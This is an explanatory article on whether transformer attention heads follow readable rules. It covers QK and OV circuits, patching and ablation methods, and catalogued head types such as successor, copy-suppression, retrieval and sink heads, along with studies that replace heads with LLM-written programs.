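# Whether attention heads follow readable rules that combine into algorithms in transformers

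## What does an attention head compute?

A transformer is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly every large language model now uses it. Most of a transformer's arithmetic deals with one word at a time. Information moves between words only through units called attention heads, and a model has from about a hundred to several thousand of them. Training adjusts a head's numbers until the whole model predicts well. Because nobody writes the head's instructions, people have to find out afterwards what it does.

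Researchers would like to know how much of a transformer's computation a person can read. Can someone write down a rule that predicts which words a single head draws on and what it passes along? Do several heads together carry out an algorithm, as a pupil does when adding two long numbers? Can a trained transformer serve as a general computer, running programs that were not in its training data? A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A head may follow a very simple rule without being part of an algorithm, and a model may run programs by means that nobody can read.

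### From text to prediction

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The splits can look arbitrary. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues point out in *PatchLens* (2026) that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer and of many thousands in large models. The model keeps one vector for each position in the text and revises it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added, and a layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer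 adds its negative.

Each block consists of an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. The MLP layer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero (many later models use a smoother function), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It applies the same function at every position and cannot move information between positions.

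After the last block, a step called unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. To produce a sentence, it appends one token to the input and runs again. Researchers have done a large share of the experiments on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *TRANSFORMER EXPLAINER* (Cho, Kim and Chau, 2025) runs this model live in a web browser, which is possible because it is small, and anyone can watch these steps on their own sentence.

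### Where to attend, what to write

At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key (multiply matching entries, add up the results) gives a score for that pair. The head turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the values. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this for all positions at once:

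Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of each query or key. The original model had eight heads per layer, with a d_k of 64. Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask sets every later position's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

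Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so without the division, a typical score with 64 entries would be around 8 in size instead of 1. When scores are that large, softmax puts almost all its weight on one position, and its gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the model's parameters, is close to zero.

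An example with invented numbers shows the whole operation. Suppose a head is working at the position of "in" in the tokens "keep this in", and its scores, after the division, are 4 for "keep", 1 for "this" and 0 for "in" itself. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 58.3, gives weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). Suppose also that the head's value and output weights turn "keep" into (3, 2), "this" into (0, 1) and "in" into (1, 0), where the first number pushes the prediction towards "mind" and the second towards "bay". The weighted sum is about (2.8, 1.9), close to what "keep" alone would have produced. The head adds this to the stream at "in", and "mind" becomes the likelier next token. The head has copied information derived from "keep" to another position, but not the word itself. It would be copying in the everyday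 sense if its weights mapped "keep" to a push towards "keep".

Elhage and colleagues rearranged the formula so that these two halves stand apart. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i and W_O for the output matrix that brings a head's result back to the width of the stream. Then

output at i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

where A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. W_Q and W_K appear only in the weights, through the product W_QᵀW_K. That is the QK circuit, and it settles where the head attends. W_O and W_V appear only in the other factor. Their product is the OV circuit, and it settles what the head writes once it has attended. One can run the model, record every attention pattern, then run it again with the patterns frozen. In a model without MLP layers, and leaving aside the rescaling of vectors between layers, the logits then become a linear function of the input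 tokens, so all the remaining difficulty lies in how the patterns arise.

The split also explains an odd kind of error. Once a head has attended to "keep", what it writes depends on "keep" and not on the token it is writing to. In small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues observed that a head which makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The push of 1.9 towards "bay" above is an example of this error. Other parts of a model can correct it.

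Heads in the same layer work independently. The original description joins their results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding the products. All the heads in a layer read the stream as it stood before the layer, so none can use what another head in that layer writes. A head in a later layer can use it, which is called composition and allows heads to do more together than a collection of single heads could. Although the heads' outputs add, their effects on the final answer do not, because later layers respond non-linearly to the sum, and this causes much of the trouble with experiments on heads.

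### Rules, algorithms and programs

A rule is a readable statement that predicts, from the input, where a head attends or what it writes, such as "attend to the previous token". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes three more complex forms. A skip-gram rule allows a gap between tokens, so a Canadian city followed at some later point by "speaks" promotes "English". An absence rule suppresses an output, so "Montreal" followed by "speaks" counts against "English". Counting rules arise when promoting and suppressing patterns compete, and the more frequent pattern determines whether the output is promoted or suppressed.

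An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a kind, including inputs longer than any in training. Column addition with carrying is an algorithm, but a memorised table of sums is not, however large or accurate, because it covers only the sums it contains. A program is a rule or an algorithm written in a formal language that a machine can run. Researchers use Python or RASP, a family of small languages whose operations mirror transformer layers. A program isn't necessarily an algorithm, since it can also be a long list of special cases.

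The word "readable" matters in these definitions because a complete description of a head may not be readable. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of one-layer attention-only models and got tables that relate tokens to tokens. Every entry had a plain meaning, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's OV table has some 2.5 billion entries, and they conceded that no one could hold such a model in mind. Such a description shows what kind of thing the head does but doesn't supply a rule.

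Work on attention heads tends to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The easiest to support is that a head's attention pattern looks regular. Anyone can now check this in the public displays that Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, which cover more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. But regular-looking patterns can mislead. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two parts of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". The examples they looked at and their analysis of the head's weights both fitted a rule covering all years from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

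Showing that a rule predicts the pattern on new inputs requires scoring it on text that wasn't used to find it. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python functions that take a sentence and predict a head's attention weights. They compared predicted and actual weights by intersection over union, which takes the smaller and the larger of the two weights for each pair of tokens and divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. A program that put all its weight on "keep" in the example above would score 0.88 for that row. However, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text nearly all the time and only occasionally do something else. A program that always predicts the first token will score well on these heads but miss the occasional behavior, which may be the part that matters.

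The most demanding claim is that the model still works when the rule replaces the head. Good prediction doesn't guarantee this, because later layers may be sensitive to a small error in the weights. In practice, though, Hayes and colleagues found that better-fitting programs did less damage when they replaced heads in the model. If the model still works after the swap, that doesn't prove the rule fits the head either, because the model may not have needed the head.

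### How researchers test an explanation

In ablation, the bluntest test of what a head does, the experimenter replaces the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and sees what the model can no longer do. If the model gets worse at a task, something in that output mattered on those inputs, but the experimenter can't tell what. For example, a head that carries the information "this is English" will look important for naming capital cities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer averages to zeros because zero has no special meaning inside the network and may be a value that later layers never normally receive. A weak effect is also poor evidence that a head does nothing, because other heads sometimes take over the work of a removed head. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this backup made up for about 70% of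 the loss.

Activation patching is a more specific test, which replaces a component's activation with one from another input. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves what a component computes, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the original, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so a shift must come from whatever distinguishes the two landmarks. The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect, and the result holds only for prompts of that sort. Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts an activation from an altered prompt into the normal run, and if the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary. Denoising puts a normal activation into the altered run, and if the behaviour comes back, that activation was sufficient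 to restore it.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same head. Suppose either of two heads is enough for a correct answer, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Denoising one head restores the answer, so its effect is 1, but noising it changes nothing, so its effect is 0. If the answer needs both heads, the results reverse. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a noising score always equals the denoising score plus an interaction term, which measures how far the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The term is −1 when either head suffices and +1 when both are necessary. Its size in real models depends heavily on the prompts. For pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, the two directions ranked heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996.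 On a task where the model must name the right one of two people, and the paired prompts differ more, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, swapping the activations of all 144 heads hurt performance on that task less than swapping only the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the circuit. Rankings of heads by patching score should therefore be reported with the direction and prompts used, and many published rankings rely on noising alone.

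Patching can also test a whole proposed algorithm, by matching its steps to parts of the network's activations and swapping those parts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible matching can align any network with any algorithm. The matching therefore needs limits, because without them a successful test isn't evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

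Hayes and colleagues tested their programs by replacement. While the model ran, they replaced a head's attention weights with the ones their program computed from the sentence. They left the head's own OV circuit in place, so a success supports a rule about where the head attends but not about what it writes. The test is convincing mainly because it compares replacement with deletion. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs preserved the model's predictions better than zeroing out the same heads, at every level of replacement they tried. In TinyLlama, which has 704 heads, they could not distinguish the effects of programs and deletion until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads. They suspect that those heads were mostly attention sinks, for which almost any harmless rule would pass because they attend mostly to a token that contributes little.

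The remaining tool describes what the heads read. In the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the current token, so rules can refer to tokens. In later layers, it holds a mixture of everything written so far, so rules need other terms. These are usually features, which are directions in the activations that stand for some recognisable property, such as "Canadian city". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) lacked a way to extract features, as Chris Olah recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Researchers now commonly look for them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d_1, d_2 and so on, and approximates each activation vector as a sum z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + … in which nearly all the coefficients z are zero. Its training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the coefficients.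 Friedman and colleagues used such a dictionary to write a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the querying position and one at the position attended to, and read rules off the largest terms.

The dictionary may not contain the model's real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained around 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the frequent ones, and the best recovered 43%. On activations from a real language model, autoencoders with some weights held at or near random values scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of their features and 0.73 against 0.72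 for editing the model's behaviour through them. A clear label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with it, and a rule stated in such features needs support from predictions and interventions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that individual neurons in MLP layers give descriptions as sparse as autoencoders do, so researchers may not need a dictionary for those layers. This helps less with heads, because they read from the residual stream, which has no neurons. Rotating the stream's axes, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

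## Which rules have been found in single heads?

The simplest rules refer only to position and need no features. A previous-token head, for example, attends from each token to the one before it. The QK circuit produces this pattern, and Elhage and colleagues describe one way it can do so. Some models mark each position with a vector of sine waves, and moving one step along the text rotates that vector by a fixed amount. If the product W_QᵀW_K contains the matching rotation, the position one step back gets the highest score. The OV circuit then carries information about the previous token to the current position, where later heads can use it, and induction heads depend on it.

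It is easy to check whether a head follows a positional rule. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models, whose encoder reads the source sentence in both directions. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In every head that met this test, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined BERT, a 2018 model that Google trained to fill in missing words. Four of its heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put that much on the next token.

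Later models have previous-token heads too. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found them in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three models that use about a billion parameters per token. A head qualified if it gave the previous token at least 100 times the weight that token would get if attention were spread evenly over the text. These heads formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the public head displays, lets visitors rank the heads of two current models, Qwen3.5-9B and Olmo 3 7B, by previous-token score. Some heads will rank highest whether or not they follow the rule, so a high rank proves little without checking the head's page, where a tool by Luger and colleagues shows the texts on which the head is most active, along with its attention patterns. Lin and Chanin found an induction head this way among the 192 heads of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, on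 a text that repeats the beetle name "Glenea anticepunctata".

Knowing that a head follows the rule isn't enough to tell what the model uses it for. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) replaced the outputs of the previous-token heads with averages in the same three models. On prompts like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ring to", where the answer is "Anna", Pythia's accuracy fell from 90% to about 8%, while OLMo's rose by 6 percentage points and OLMoE's by 26. When the task was to continue sequences such as weekdays, OLMoE's accuracy fell by 58 points.

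### Skip-trigrams

A head can also follow rules about specific tokens. Elhage and colleagues wrote the logits of a one-layer model without MLP layers as a sum of separate paths. The direct path runs from the current token to the output and can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely", which they called skip-trigrams (A … B C). The head's QK circuit gives a table of how strongly B attends to A, and its OV circuit gives one of how much attending to A raises the logit of C.

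The researchers then looked up the largest entries. "Israel", followed later by "K", promotes "nes", because the tokenizer splits "Knesset". Most of the rules they found were forms of copying. A name like "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and promote "alph".

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used eigenvalues to count the copying heads. If the OV table M satisfies Mv = λv with λ positive, then v is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but 10 of the 12 heads had clearly more positive ones. This shows copying only on average, since a head whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

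The "keep … in bay" error from the previous section follows from the form of these rules. A head's push towards C is a product,

f(A, B, C) = f₁(A, B) · f₂(A, C)

where f₁ is the attention weight (which also depends on the competing tokens) and f₂ is the OV entry. Dividing the push towards "mind" by the push towards "bay" cancels f₁, so the ratio is the same after "in" as after "at". Elhage and colleagues saw such errors often but did not measure how much they cost the model.

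Heads in deeper models can rarely be read this directly, because their inputs are mixtures rather than single tokens. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some blend of gender, number and tense from nearby words. The skip-gram rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted in 2025 have the same form as token-based ones, but with features in place of tokens.

### Heads that track grammar

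Clark and colleagues tested each of BERT's 144 heads as a parser. For every word in a set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, they took the other word to which the head gave the most attention and checked it against the grammatical annotation. Many grammatical relations link nearby words, so for comparison they also scored the best rule that picks a word at a fixed distance, such as "always choose the word two places to the left".

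| Relation | Best head, % correct | Best fixed offset, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive to its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

A head that scored 70% on noun modifiers did no better than a rule that always chooses the next word. For direct objects, though, the head far outscored any rule that picks a word at a fixed distance. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing. It chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the mentions' main words and 69% for a small hand-written system.

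No single head parses sentences. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention of all the heads plus word vectors, and it found the right governing word 77% of the time, so the grammatical information is spread over many heads. Heads that follow a grammatical rule do so only where it applies. The direct-object head attends from objects to verbs, but from non-nouns it mostly attends to [SEP], a marker that separates passages in BERT's input.

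Voita and colleagues found similar heads in translation models. They counted a head as syntactic if it beat a baseline that always picks the word at the best fixed offset by at least 10%. In a model trained on a standard English–Russian corpus, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. The best head for finding a verb's subject scored 45% in that model but 77% in one trained on film subtitles. Voita and colleagues suspect that the mix of "I", "you" and "she" in subtitles makes the subject more important for choosing the Russian verb form. They also found a first-layer head that attends to rare words. In the subtitle model, it picked the rarest word in the sentence 66% of the time and one of the two rarest 83% of the time.

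These scores measure where a head attends, not what it writes. They also come from models in which words can attend in both directions. In a model with a causal mask, only the later word of a pair can attend to the earlier one. Neuronpedia's rankings cover induction, previous-token attention, self-attention and entropy (how widely a head spreads its attention), so finding a direct-object head in a current model still requires a purpose-built test.

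### Successor heads

Some heads have their clearest rule in the OV circuit. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They could test this from the weights alone. They took a token's vector, passed it through the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits:

logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E t)

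Here t is the token, W_E the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other weekday. To count as a successor head, it had to pass on more than half of the tokens tested, which came from eight sequences, including numbers up to 200, months and letters. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

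The best head in Pythia-1.4B relies on features that represent a last digit, so the same feature is active on "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". A linear classifier trained only on numerals identified the correct last digit for 94 of 102 tokens in the other sequences. When Gould and colleagues edited the input by subtracting the "5" feature from "fifth" and adding the "7" feature, the head promoted "eighth". If the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20–29 and in 53% for months. If it was smaller, they often failed because the head favours later members of a sequence. The edits didn't work for weekdays or letters. The digit features are therefore only part of the mechanism.

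On ordinary text, stepping to the next item accounted for 38.2% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. Much of the rest came from other tasks, such as completing acronyms.

Xu's 2026 experiments seem at first to count against successor heads. Xu searched for them by attention pattern, expecting a successor head to attend from the latest item in a sequence to that same item. In OLMo 1B, the top five candidates were all in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 80.5% to zero, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 points on average. In OLMoE, removing the candidates lowered accuracy by only 2 points. In Pythia 1B, 91% of the top candidate's attention went to the preceding token and 7% to the current one.

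First-layer heads run before the first MLP layer, so they cannot carry out the operation that Gould and colleagues described, which starts from that layer's output. Xu's search therefore found a different kind of head. The results are evidence against using attention patterns to find heads whose rule describes their output, and it remains unclear whether these three models have successor heads in the original sense.

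### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) described both where a head attends and how it changes the model's prediction, and measured how much of the head's effect their rule explained. They studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7). The rule is that if the model is about to predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

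The head's weights fit this rule. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten that fall the most. To test the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues used the direction that represents a predicted token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The predicted token's own key scored highest for 95.7% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might only be matching identical tokens. But the match was weaker when the query came from the token as an input rather than as a prediction, which counts against that explanation.

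They then deleted everything in the head that the rule doesn't cover. At each position they kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these only the part that pushes against the token itself. They measured the resulting change in predictions by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and calculated

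share explained = 1 − D(rule only) / D(head removed)

The rule explained 76.9% on ordinary web text. Restricting only where the head reads from gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the shortfall comes from the output. In the 1% of cases where removing the head had the largest effect, the rule explained 88.1%.

This evidence is strong, but the test kept the head's real attention weights on the permitted tokens, so it didn't check whether the rule could predict those weights. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

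Copy suppression also explains part of the backup effect that makes ablation hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the correct name on the two-person task. When an experimenter removes them, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so their negative contribution shrinks. L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer account for 39% of the compensation.

### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy from far back in a long input. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes how researchers find them with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They insert the answer to a question (the needle) at a random place among irrelevant passages, then ask the model the question. As the model writes the answer, a head performs a copy-paste step if it attends to the token in the needle that the model is about to produce. The head's retrieval score is the frequency of these steps, and every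 head that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a retrieval head.

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head". Its most useful finding is that a version of Llama 2 with further training on long inputs and a chat version of Qwen used the same retrieval heads as their base models. According to the paper, missing retrieval heads also cause the factual errors that follow some methods of compressing a model's stored keys and values.

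The score rewards only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that find a relevant passage which the model then paraphrases or reasons about. The paper cites evidence that heads chosen by this score transfer poorly between domains. The definition also doesn't distinguish a retrieval head from an induction head that copies over a long distance.

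### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. In many heads, most of the weight then goes to a token that is always present. Clark and colleagues saw this in BERT, where more than half the attention in layers 6–10 went to [SEP], compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. They also found that, from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to [SEP] hardly affected BERT's output, and concluded that attending to [SEP] works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing.

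Models that predict the next token usually use the first token as an attention sink, a default target for attention. The rule is "attend to position 0 unless something else scores higher". In the QK circuit, the first token's key lies well apart from the other keys. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks became steadily stronger as head size grew from 8 to 128 dimensions, since a larger space leaves more room for this separation. The OV circuit adds little that varies with the text.

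Sinks are very common. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites a finding by Gu and colleagues that over 70% of heads show sink behaviour on the first token. Xu gives a range of 43–78% of heads for models with about a billion active parameters.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored each head by how much attention it gives the first token, averaged over all positions. They then removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a high-scoring head barely changed the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The effect of removing a low-scoring head varied more, and some of these heads mattered. Removing many of the highest-scoring heads together hurt performance, as these results show. Accuracy is the average over eight multiple-choice tests, and higher perplexity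 means worse prediction of ordinary text.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy before → after | Perplexity before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 → 0.694 | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Llama's perplexity nearly tripled, but its average accuracy fell by only four points, so multiple-choice tests alone would understate how important these heads are.

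A head that attends mostly to the first token, called a sink head, may also do something else on some inputs. Xu gave models prompts like "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and selected the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the correct city. In OLMo, all five were mainly sink heads, and removing them lowered accuracy by 27 points. In Pythia, four of the five were mainly sink heads, and removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. A head's usual attention pattern therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on a given task.

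### How many heads does a model need?

Sok and colleagues' work continues a line of pruning experiments from 2019. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from a trained English–French translation model without retraining it. Of the 96 heads in its encoder, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and for half of those, the translations improved. When they removed heads together, they could take out only about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance dropped sharply. Most layers needed only one head, but leaving one head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered the translation model's BLEU score by at least 13.5 points from about 36. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

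Voita and colleagues removed far more heads, 38 of the encoder's 48, with a loss of 0.15 BLEU. They gave every head a gate that could close, added a penalty for open gates and continued training, which let the remaining heads adapt. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammar as well. Heads with recognisable roles survived longest, and with 17 heads left, the encoder still had every role they had identified. They also pruned heads throughout the model, then trained new models from scratch with the same layouts. The new models scored between 0.01 and 0.5 BLEU points lower than the pruned ones, so heads that can be removed from a trained model may still have helped during training.

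These results weaken most claims about "most heads". A model that can lose almost any one head can't necessarily lose most of them together, and a head that other heads can replace may still contribute to the output. The number of heads that fit a rule is also a poor measure of how much of the model the rule explains. In a model where 78% of heads are sinks, "attend to the first token" correctly describes most heads but leaves nearly all the movement of information between tokens unexplained. Estimates of the share of heads that are specialised also vary with the model. Xu put it at 17–19% across several smaller models, but a count of heads whose attention to induction targets stood out from chance gave 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE.

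## How much of a model's attention can be written as explicit rules?

Researchers found most of the rules in the previous section by looking for a particular pattern and keeping the heads that showed it. This method can't measure how much of a model the rules cover, because it leaves out heads that match no known pattern. Measuring that requires examining every head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by hand, inspecting the ten features that each head contributed to most and noting what they had in common. The paper calls this a rough heuristic, since a head with several roles may show only its most prominent one in a list of ten.

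Two later studies automated the work. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write a program for every head in four models to predict where the head attends. Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from the weights of GPT-2 small to predict when a head writes a given feature.

### Programs that predict attention from text

Hayes and colleagues ran their four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded the attention weights of every head. BERT-base and GPT-2 small have 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B has 704 and Llama-3B has 672. For each head, they took the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed them as token pairs in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a Python function that takes only a text and returns a complete table of attention weights. The function could call standard sentence-parsing software but had no access to the original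 model's internal vectors.

An automatic check rejected functions that didn't run and scored the others by how far their weights were from the real ones. The researchers showed Claude the texts on which its function had done best and worst, and had it revise the function once. They kept whichever version did better on held-out texts. The process used fewer than 4,000 candidate functions, cost about $150, and produced 1,664 programs, one for each head.

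*Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, presents three short programs of this kind. The simplest puts all of a token's weight on the next token. Another divides the weight equally among later punctuation marks, or leaves it on the current token if there are none. The third runs a grammatical parser and links each word to the words that depend on it. All three look ahead in the text, so they suit BERT but not a model with a causal mask. The parsing program is also flawed because it numbers words, while the head works on tokens. If the tokenizer splits one word in two, every later weight goes to the wrong position.

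To measure fit, the researchers used intersection over union (IoU). If A is the head's table of weights and Â the program's, then

IoU = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

where both sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose a text has three tokens and the head's weights are (1) at the first position, (0.7, 0.3) at the second and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) at the third. A program that puts everything on the first token gives (1), (1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The smaller weights add up to 1 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.5 and the larger ones to 1 + 1.3 + 1.2 = 3.5, so the score is 0.71. Since the weights at each position sum to one, the program has placed 2.5 of the 3 units of attention correctly, or 83%. A score of s always corresponds to a correctly placed share of 2s/(1 + s), so IoU looks harsher than it is. The program also gets the first row right for free, because with a causal mask the first token can attend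 only to itself.

With the best available program for each head, scores averaged 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B, so the programs placed roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of the attention correctly. BERT did worst, with low scores for most of its heads. Hayes and colleagues suspect that its attention is harder to capture in a program because it runs in both directions.

They also argue that larger models are easier to describe, because each of their many heads can have a narrower job. The evidence is thin. It comes from only three causal models, and the paper's appendix describes the scores in Llama-3B as generally moderate compared with the high-confidence matches in GPT-2, which contradicts the averages in the main text. A larger share of attention sinks would also raise the average without any head becoming more specialised. Sinks do seem to matter a good deal, since first-token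 programs dominate GPT-2's early layers, though programs about grammar take a larger share in the middle. Hayes and colleagues caution that heads in the same category may still behave differently on tokens where they depart from that category's pattern.

### Why a head's best program often came from another head

The averages above use the best-scoring program for each head from its model's whole library. In many cases, Claude had written that program for a different head.

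One reason is that many heads do nearly the same thing. If hundreds of heads attend mostly to the first token, the library will contain hundreds of versions of one program, and tiny differences will determine which fits a given head best. Hayes and colleagues think the result suggests that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. Another reason is that Claude worked from a small sample of the largest weights and sometimes added structure that wasn't there, such as a diagonal line of attention in a BERT head. Picking the maximum of several hundred scores also favours programs that suit the test texts by chance.

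A borrowed program can still be a good description of a head if it predicts the head's attention on new text. But borrowing makes the method more like cataloguing common patterns and assigning each head to the closest one than reverse-engineering heads one at a time.

### Running the model with programs in place of heads

To test whether the fit was close enough for the model to still predict text well, Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention weights of more and more heads with the output of their programs, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. In the best case among the four models, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16%, so the model gave the correct next token about 14% less probability, on a geometric average. Those heads were the easiest to describe, and the test used the same collection of stories that the programs came from.

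The programs also worked on unfamiliar material. On six multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and cause and effect, they could replace 30–40% of the learned attention tables in all four models without a significant drop in accuracy. Some models even improved slightly when only a few tables were replaced, and Hayes and colleagues thought this might resemble the effect of pruning. However, multiple-choice accuracy is a forgiving measure, because a model only has to rate the right answer above a few wrong ones.

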